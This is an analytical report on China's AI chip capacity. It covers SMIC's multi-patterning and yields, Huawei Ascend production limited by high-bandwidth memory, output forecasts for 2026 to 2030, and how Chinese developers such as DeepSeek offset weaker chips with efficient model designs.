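Here NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the film and the mask but cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. In theory they can print lines about 72 nanometres apart, and in practice factories manage 76 to 80. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33, which gives a theoretical limit of about 20 nanometres and a practical one of around 30. The finest metal lines in SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nanometres apart. A DUV scanner can't print them in one exposure, though an EUV scanner just about could.

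Factories with only DUV scanners therefore build up fine patterns in several rounds, a method called multi-patterning. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks and prints the second set of lines between the first. CSIS compares this to overlaying several less detailed stencils. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, describes the version SMIC uses for its densest layers. The factory prints coarse lines, deposits a thin film that clings to both sides of each line, and removes the original lines. This leaves two narrow strips for every line, which act as the mask for etching. The pitch is halved from 80 nanometres to 40. A second round halves it again to 20, so a pitch of 32.5 nanometres requires both rounds, or quadruple patterning. The strips form long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap.

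Each extra round takes time. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to finish from the start of its wafer, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. The extra rounds also reduce the number of wafers each scanner can process, because a layer that needs three exposures occupies a scanner three times.

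Alignment gets harder too. At a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, each line is about 16 nanometres wide, so a shift of four nanometres is a quarter of a line's width. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that such errors become more serious as factories push multi-patterning further, and *The Fab visualizations*, an online book about chip factories, adds that a misalignment between exposures can ruin a transistor. These errors lower the yield, the share of dies that work, because losses compound with each step. If each of 40 extra steps ruined only half a per cent of the dies, the factory would lose 18 per cent of them.

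### SMIC's processes and yields

The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of technology, not the size of anything on the chip. SMIC reached that generation in 2022 with a process it calls N+1, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible. But TSMC had already used DUV scanners, as SMIC did, to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. SMIC's work drew wide attention in 2023, when Huawei sold a phone with a SMIC-made processor, the Kirin 9000S. The chip's lower metal layers had nearly the same pitch as those of TSMC's 2018 chips, according to *The Fab visualizations*, and the design looked like a serious commercial product.

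SMIC's newest process in mass production is N+3, which is used to make the Kirin 9030, a phone processor. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that the chip has a metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres. That is about 10 per cent tighter than in Intel's latest laptop chips, though they call the comparison cherry-picked. Overall, N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, TSMC's improved 7-nanometre process. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, considers N+3 well short of a true 5-nanometre process and expects significant yield problems, according to 3DTested. A teardown described in Lee (2026), *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, found that the Kirin 9030 is much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

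Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia has chosen for its Rubin chips fits 224 million in the same area. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20 per cent, and Epoch AI expects the company to remain in the 5-to-7-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade.

Reports of SMIC's yields vary a great deal. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50 per cent at 7 nanometres, against 90 per cent at TSMC. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Ascend dies and 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures need not conflict, because yield depends on the size of the die. If defects fall at random on the wafer, then

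yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a 70 per cent yield, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect rate to larger dies, using a standard formula for how many fit on a round wafer.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
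|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |

Each accelerator contains two dies, so a wafer gives about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. This helps explain why the 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, is slower than the older 910C. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three quarters. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, sees the lower speed as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in volume. They probably are, but the 950's smaller die is also a sensible response, because at the defect rate in the table, a wafer of 950s delivers more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

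### Dies from TSMC

Until recently Huawei didn't have to rely on SMIC's yields, because TSMC made dies for Chinese firms that were acting for Huawei, in violation of the export controls. Blablová and Rahman put the number of dies at over two million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 2.9 million, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through one intermediary, Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported it to the authorities, and says it followed the rules itself. The US government has since required chip manufacturers to check such customers more closely.

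These dies distort the record of Chinese production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and say the numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC stockpile. According to IFP, every known teardown of an Ascend as of October 2025 had found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Extending the trend from those two years would therefore project growth that depended partly on a stockpile.

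Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about mid-2026. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC now manufactures the Ascend 950PR on its N+3 process. But Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has its data-centre processors and network switches made at TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for accelerators.

### High-bandwidth memory

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory dies, etches thousands of vertical holes through them, fills the holes with copper and bonds the dies into a stack eight or twelve high. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If 97 per cent of layers succeed, 78 per cent of eight-high stacks work, but only 69 per cent of twelve-high ones.

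China also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between the announcement and the deadline, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total purchases at 13 million. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

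That leaves CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC. CXMT is already a large manufacturer of ordinary memory, with capacity for more than 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, but it had put only about 5,000 a month into HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To expand, CXMT has to install equipment for making the holes and stacks, then learn to use it with few failures. It also has a commercial reason to go slowly, because a worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory very profitable. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier. Beijing could press the company to convert its lines faster, but CXMT would lose some of those sales.

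The Chinese government's requests in trade talks are further evidence that memory is the scarcest input. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

### Packaging, design software and spare parts

Packaging, the last stage, connects the processor dies and memory stacks through a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. It is less of an obstacle than memory, because China has decades of experience through firms such as JCET and Tongfu and can still import many of the tools. But Epoch AI assumes that 20 per cent of Huawei's 910C packages fail, and each failure wastes good dies and scarce memory. Each failure will waste more silicon as Huawei puts more into each package.

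Engineers also need electronic design automation, the software that turns a circuit design into instructions for a factory and checks that the result will work. American companies have long led this field. CSIS reports that Huawei is trying to replace American components throughout its supply chain, including this software, but had to start almost from scratch, without the decades of factory experience built into the established programs. SMIC's approach makes good software more valuable, because part of N+3's density comes from adjusting the chip's design and the manufacturing process to suit each other. Huawei has still kept producing new designs, so having to replace the software seems to have slowed its work but not stopped it.

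Public evidence on spare parts is thin. Scanners and etching machines have lasers, pumps, valves and chambers that need replacing, and multi-patterning wears them out faster because each wafer passes through the machines more often. A shortage of parts could reduce existing output, whereas a ban on new machines only limits growth. Patel and colleagues note that suppliers in countries without matching controls, such as the Swiss firm VAT Group, can still ship critical components to China. They also describe years' worth of stockpiled equipment and a Huawei-backed company, SiCarrier, that copies foreign tools. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Chinese factories now have instructions to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers. That should make them less dependent on foreign parts in time, though new domestic tools may lower yields at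 first.

### From wafers to accelerators

Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2026 SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below, and CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks. Suppose SMIC gives a sixth of that capacity, 10,000 wafers a month, to dies for the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, and Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's stacks, as Epoch AI assumes. Each chip needs two dies and four stacks.

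| Step | Processor dies | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in a year | 120,000 wafers | 2 million stacks |
| Usable by Huawei | 6 million dies, at 50 per wafer | 1.5 million stacks |
| Enough for | 3 million chips | 375,000 chips |
| After losing 20% in packaging | 2.4 million chips | 300,000 chips |

Huawei can finish only 300,000 chips, because the memory runs out when seven eighths of the dies are still unused. Doubling SMIC's yield would not increase output. Dies would become the scarcer input only if the yield fell from 35 per cent to about 4 per cent. About 1,250 wafers a month, roughly 2 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity, would provide enough dies to use up all the memory.

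Huawei's 950PR has the same dies as its 950DT but appears to use slower, ordinary memory. It reads 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with four for the 950DT. This makes it better suited to processing a user's prompt than to writing the answer, because processing the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei planned about 750,000 of these chips for 2026 and expected demand to exceed that.

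This shortfall is hard to explain if dies are as plentiful as the example implies. At 50 working dies per wafer, 750,000 chips would need only about 3,100 wafers a month. SMIC may be using only a small part of its 60,000 wafers for N+3, or its N+3 yields may be far lower than 35 per cent. A yield of 11 per cent on 10,000 wafers a month would give almost exactly 750,000 chips. SMIC may well be limiting the number of 950PRs, although HBM is clearly the limit for 950DTs.

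### Estimates for 2026

Forecasts that IFP gathered in October 2025 put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million, so Huawei would make 0.9 to 2.3 per cent as much.

The two ends of that range come from different methods. The low figure, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, equals about 310,000 910Cs, close to what CXMT's memory would support. The high figure, from Bloomberg, matches a plan described in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* to make up to 1.6 million dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so the plan would yield up to 800,000 chips, not 1.6 million, provided Huawei can find enough memory for them.

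Comparing these figures with later ones also requires checking how each source converts chips to H100-equivalents. IFP counts one B300 as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5 because it includes the B300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. With this conversion, IFP's range for Huawei is 235,000 to 606,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's more recent median is higher, at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculates how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100. Its total differs slightly from Epoch AI's because of rounding.

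| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR accounts for most of the difference from the older forecasts. Without it, Epoch AI's total would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, well within IFP's range. Huawei built the chip around ordinary memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

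Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. IFP estimates that Nvidia makes just under two thirds of American-designed accelerators, which puts Huawei at about 2.4 per cent of the American total. Bresnick's figure of less than 1 per cent counts only the 750,000 newest chips. CFR used deliberately generous assumptions, with Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still estimated Huawei's computing power at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

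Epoch AI's median is probably the best single figure, though it may be slightly high. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of the year, so any delay would push those chips into 2027, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. More than a third of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory in the 910C, most of which comes from a stockpile Huawei can't replenish. CXMT's new production will have to replace that memory before it can add to the total.

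### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year. In September 2026 it brought part of the plan forward. It will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT will arrive three quarters early. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei also admitted its supply can't keep up with demand.

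Launching the 960DT earlier does little for total output while memory is scarce. The chip will carry 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to have 96 gigabytes, because CXMT can more easily make the shorter memory stacks. The same supply of memory would therefore be enough for only a third as many 960DTs as 950DTs. Each 960DT would be about twice as fast, so their combined arithmetic speed would be a third lower. Buyers would still gain something, since each AI model would fit on fewer chips.

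The 960DT should roughly match an H100 in arithmetic performance, more than four years after the H100 appeared. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. Because SMIC's processes improve slowly, most of these gains must come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both reduce yields.

Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is practising on phone processors, where it reports a 54 per cent gain in density. Large accelerator dies are much harder to stack. If 12 per cent of them work and the factory bonds whole wafers together without sorting the dies, only 1 or 2 per cent of the pairs will have two working dies. Testing the dies first would avoid most of this waste but requires slower, more exact assembly. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

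Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. In this forecast, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to ninefold. Huawei's output is closer to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, rising from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's to 3.2 per cent. If Huawei also had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, it would still reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

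In an optimistic scenario for 2030 that Epoch AI describes as rough, Chinese companies make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but four to six times all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China had at the end of 2025. China could therefore fall further behind in relative terms but still gain enough computing power for very large training runs, if the software and the links between chips are good enough.

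### The EUV prototype

China has built a prototype EUV scanner, but it had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*. People familiar with the project said commercial production might not begin until around 2030. CSIS relayed an earlier report that Huawei was aiming for 5-nanometre production in 2026 and volume manufacturing in 2027. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made advanced scanners will be ready before 2030.

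The main Chinese design, like ASML's, produces EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and less than 1 per cent of the energy reaches the wafer. A commercial machine also has to align each layer precisely and run day and night. ASML delivered its first demonstration machines in 2006, but phones with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know the approach works, but four or five years from prototype to volume production would be very fast.

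Domestic DUV scanners could matter sooner, because SMIC's current method depends on imported ones. IFP reports that Chinese firms are testing a DUV prototype designed for 28-nanometre chips. ASML took 15 years to get from its first commercial machine of this type to the ones TSMC used for 7-nanometre production. One analyst IFP cites doesn't expect Chinese toolmakers to gain a meaningful market share within ten years.

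### Capacity announcements and better signs

Announced capacity usually overstates near-term output. CXMT's forecast of 30,000 HBM wafers a month is for the end of 2026. If capacity climbs evenly from 5,000 a month, CXMT will start about 210,000 wafers that year, compared with 360,000 if it ran at 30,000 a month all year. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so only wafers started by the end of July can become finished chips in 2026. Including wafers started in late 2025, that is about 110,000 at most. SMIC's cycle is eight months, so a wafer started in May 2026 becomes an accelerator in 2027.

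Capacity figures are also hard to compare because they cover different ranges of chip technology. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within about two years, and 500,000 by 2030. It puts current capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 for everything from 22 nanometres down, while Patel and colleagues give 60,000 for 7 nanometres and below alone. Phone processors and rival accelerators compete for the same wafers. Company revenue is an equally poor guide to AI chip output. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's sales reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company credited AI-related demand, but the products it named were power chips, specialty memory and controllers.

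IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would rise 2.75-fold during 2026. Even if that happens, Huawei can't turn the extra dies into Ascend 950DT chips without more high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Taking apart chips that Huawei sells in large numbers would give the best evidence of a faster rise. Finding Chinese HBM in them, especially in twelve-high stacks, would mean that CXMT had solved its hardest problem. A 950DT with 144 gigabytes on general sale would also suggest this. A return to large dies would suggest that SMIC has far fewer defects. Halving the defect rate in the earlier example would raise the yield of a 910C-sized die from 18 to 42 per cent. Shorter waits for customers would be another good sign, as would Beijing dropping HBM from its requests to Washington.

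Equipment orders give an earlier but less certain warning. Epoch AI points to Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding dies together. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in early 2025 to 45 per cent by the end of the year. Some of the machines sold there may be for stacking Ascend dies or HBM, but Chinese makers of other chips could also have bought them.

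## Using older and weaker chips for advanced models

Chinese developers make up for having fewer and weaker AI chips by connecting more of them for each job and by designing models that need less computing. These methods have been enough to produce models some months behind the best American ones. But they are a poor way to catch up, because American laboratories can use them too, with about ten times as much compute.

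### Connecting more chips

A developer can replace one strong chip with several weak ones, but the weak chips have to exchange more data, over links far slower than a chip's own memory. Chipmakers therefore connect a limited number of chips in each group with their fastest network and use a slower one between groups. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia puts 72 chips in a rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes a second each. On paper, the Huawei group computes about 60 per cent faster than a rack of B300s and has more than twice the memory.

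Huawei planned to ship a much larger group, of 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026. Huawei can't build a network that lets that many chips exchange data at full speed, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod, and eight pods in all. Traffic between distant chips shares a few links and may have to queue. Huawei advertises one terabyte a second per chip, which is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data may reach distant chips more slowly. The design suits work that developers can divide so that most heavy traffic stays between nearby chips.

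Software determines how much of the hardware's speed a developer gets. Most AI developers use Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, and Epoch AI says Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has had more success with its own models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers chose a model design that suited the chips and reorganised the work across about 6,000 of them. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, rose from 18.9 to 30 per cent. CANN should improve as more developers use it and find its faults.

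### Two clusters of equal speed

The table compares two clusters that each have a peak speed of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The power and cost figures come from scaling down Epoch AI's estimates for two real sites: Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026) and SpaceXAI's in Tennessee (*Colossus 2*, 2026). The last two rows use estimates from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) that one Nvidia B300-class chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips in serving customers and eight to ten in training.

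| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 132,000 |
| Power for the computers | 85 MW | 210 MW |
| Capital cost | $3.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Total memory bandwidth (million GB/s) | 320 | 420 |
| Useful output when serving customers | 100% | 66–110% |
| Useful output in training | 100% | 33–41% |

The Huawei cluster does fairly well at serving customers because that work depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and it has a third more bandwidth than the Nvidia cluster. In training, it does less than half as much work as the Nvidia cluster, partly because of number formats. DeepSeek and others train in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's 910C chip doesn't support. The 910C can run the finished model by converting it to whole numbers, but for training it has to use 16-bit arithmetic, at 752 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's B300 does about 5,000 trillion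 at 8 bits, nearly seven times as many.

Breakdowns account for some of the rest. Take a hypothetical cluster in which each chip fails once in five years on average, and the whole cluster loses ten minutes per failure while operators restart from a saved copy. With 40,000 chips, it would have a failure about every 66 minutes and lose 13 per cent of its time, compared with a failure every 20 minutes and a loss of a third with 132,000 chips. Cunningham also assumes heavy losses, with large Ascend clusters making progress for only 40 to 75 per cent of a training run.

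*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. But power is a small part of the cost of using weak chips. The Huawei cluster in the table needs an extra 125 megawatts, which costs about $55 million a year at five US cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with an extra capital cost of $4.7 billion. Plentiful electricity helps China more by letting it build quickly than by lowering costs. SpaceXAI had to install gas turbines across the state border to get Colossus 2 running soon enough.

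Huawei's newer 950DT may use less power than the 910C for the same work, but estimates differ on how it compares with Nvidia's chips. Cunningham estimates that it needs a third as much energy per token as the 910C, about the same as Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI's less favourable projection, for a new building at Horinger, implies about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT, compared with 2.1 kilowatts for each Nvidia chip at Colossus 2, and the Nvidia chip does roughly three times as much work.

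### Nvidia chips that China could buy legally

Many of the chips used for China's current models are Nvidia designs that the company weakened to comply with the export controls. In each version, Nvidia reduced whichever aspect of performance the rules measured at the time.

| Chip | What Nvidia changed | Number sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 (2022–23) | Cut link speed to 400 GB/s, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100 | About 790,000 |
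| H20 (2024–25) | Cut arithmetic to about 15% of the H100's, kept fast memory | About 1.5 million |
| H200 (2026) | Nothing; Washington relaxed the rule instead | About 20,000 in the largest reported deliveries |

Good engineering could recover most of what the A800 and H800 lost. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by scheduling the work so that data moved between chips while they were calculating. The H20 lost much more. Its total processing performance is about 2,400, half the main threshold in the October 2023 rule.

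CSIS, the source of the A800 and H800 figure, had projected sales of 1.9 million H20s and a planned successor by the end of 2025. The licence requirement of April 2025 interrupted those sales. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter.

The H200 is the first Nvidia chip since the H800 that China can legally buy whose processor has not been cut down, but few have arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Washington had licensed more buyers. The same week, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters,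 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had since received about 10,000 each. Those roughly 20,000 chips equal about a quarter of Horinger's capacity.

As of December 2026, Beijing seems to restrict China's access to Nvidia's H200 chips more than Washington does. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster. China admits the chips case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

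Beijing could change this quickly. If ten companies each used a full allowance, China would gain a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. CFR considers a larger case of three million H200s in a year and finds that China could not make that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Models that need less computing

The largest saving in computation comes from mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters among many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are used for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on its V4 models, reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb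 of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 10²⁵ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 33 times as many.

Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic per token but no less memory, because any token may use any expert, so all the experts must be kept in memory. Storing 1.6 trillion parameters at four bits each takes 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s. These models therefore suit chips with plenty of memory but slow arithmetic, such as the H20 and the 910C.

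Sparse attention reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model also stores a record of each earlier token in the key-value cache, which takes up high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek-V4 merges the records of neighbouring tokens, then uses only the merged records that seem most relevant. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and a cache 10 per cent the size.

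A later DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model that goes further by sharing one cache between layers and storing it in four-bit numbers. The cache for a million tokens takes 0.89 gigabytes, compared with 389 in DeepSeek's first model. The model also uses 16 billion parameters per token when writing but eight billion when reading, which helps agents because they read far more than they write.

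Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits halves the memory a model needs and, on chips built for the shorter format, at least doubles the speed. Rounding errors can build up and damage the model, so DeepSeek trains V4 to tolerate the rounding. V4's experts use four-bit numbers, which saves memory but not time on current chips, because those numbers still have to be multiplied by eight-bit ones.

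Using fewer bits helps Chinese developers, but it helps anyone with the newest American chips more. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at eight-bit precision, and nearly seven times as fast at four-bit precision.

### Whether efficiency can replace scale

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash scores about as well on knowledge and reasoning as the base version of V4-Pro, released five months earlier, with a quarter as many active parameters. Efficiency gains of this size narrow the gap between China and the United States only if China benefits from them more, though some people take them as evidence that chips matter less than they did.

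Suppose a Chinese developer with 130,000 B300-equivalents, the average for the leading five, finds a way to get the same results with a quarter of the compute. Its chips can now do the work of 520,000. An American developer with 1.37 million then has 2.6 times as much effective compute, down from more than ten times. Once the American developer adopts the method too, the ratio returns to more than ten. The Chinese developer's gain therefore depends on how long it can keep the method to itself, and DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail.

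American developers adopt such methods. Nvidia's models, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), use mixture-of-experts designs, and Nvidia trained them on its GB200 and GB300 chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly know what DeepSeek has published, but they say much less than Nvidia about how they build their models, so outsiders can't tell how much they borrow.

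Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with little compute could gain more from efficiency than rivals with more compute. Scarcity pushes them to try risky ideas that save compute. But finding new methods takes many experiments, on which AI companies spend most of their compute, and some methods save more on larger models. Copying American ideas helps Chinese laboratories catch up, though researchers and ideas also move the other way, and a copied idea may need a new training run of several months. The essay identifies a clearer advantage in distillation, but concludes that all of this probably does not make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

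That judgement rests on thin evidence, as the essay acknowledges, but V4 is consistent with it. DeepSeek's paper puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, even with all these savings. Memory is a partial exception, because high-bandwidth memory is China's scarcest input. A smaller cache may therefore help Chinese developers somewhat more than American ones, especially if it lets them use chips with ordinary memory.

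### Training and running models on Chinese chips

A claim that a model "uses" Chinese chips may mean that it was pre-trained on them, post-trained on them, or only runs on them. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the hardest because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks. Post-training adjusts the model with much less data. Running the finished model is the easiest because small groups of chips can work independently.

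| Model | Developer | Use of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | Trained on about 6,000 Ascends |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | Pre-trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Runs on Ascends; they did some of the training, at an undisclosed stage |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Probably trained on Nvidia chips |

LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a large model. Meituan, the food-delivery company that developed it, says the training run finished without returning to an earlier saved copy. It also says its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. But Meituan hasn't disclosed the training time, utilisation or failure rate, and LongCat performs about as well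 as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and worse than the best American models.

Reports of post-training on Ascend chips call for more caution. Tom's Hardware reports that a group including Huawei post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a stable run with the smaller V4-Flash on 128 chips. That run covered at most 840 million tokens, compared with the 32 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train the model. It shows that the software works at that size, but provides little evidence of whether tens of thousands of chips could stay synchronized for a month.

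DeepSeek seems to use Ascend chips mainly to serve customers. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Ascends, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham estimates that these Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly V4-Flash, enough for the 3 to 10 trillion that DeepSeek's paying customers probably use.

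TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but has no current plans to train models on them. Outlook Business adds that Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order. Running its models for customers on Ascend chips still helps DeepSeek's training, because it frees Nvidia chips for training.

ByteDance and Alibaba had been slow to buy Huawei's 910C chip but planned to order the 950PR after successful tests, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026).

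### Concentrating chips in one laboratory

Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS essay, expected the United States to have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He didn't think this gap was decisive, because China needed only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, just as a country can deter a nuclear attack without having as many warheads as its rival. The largest American training cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips. Harithas thought China could match that and perhaps keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 to 500,000 chips.

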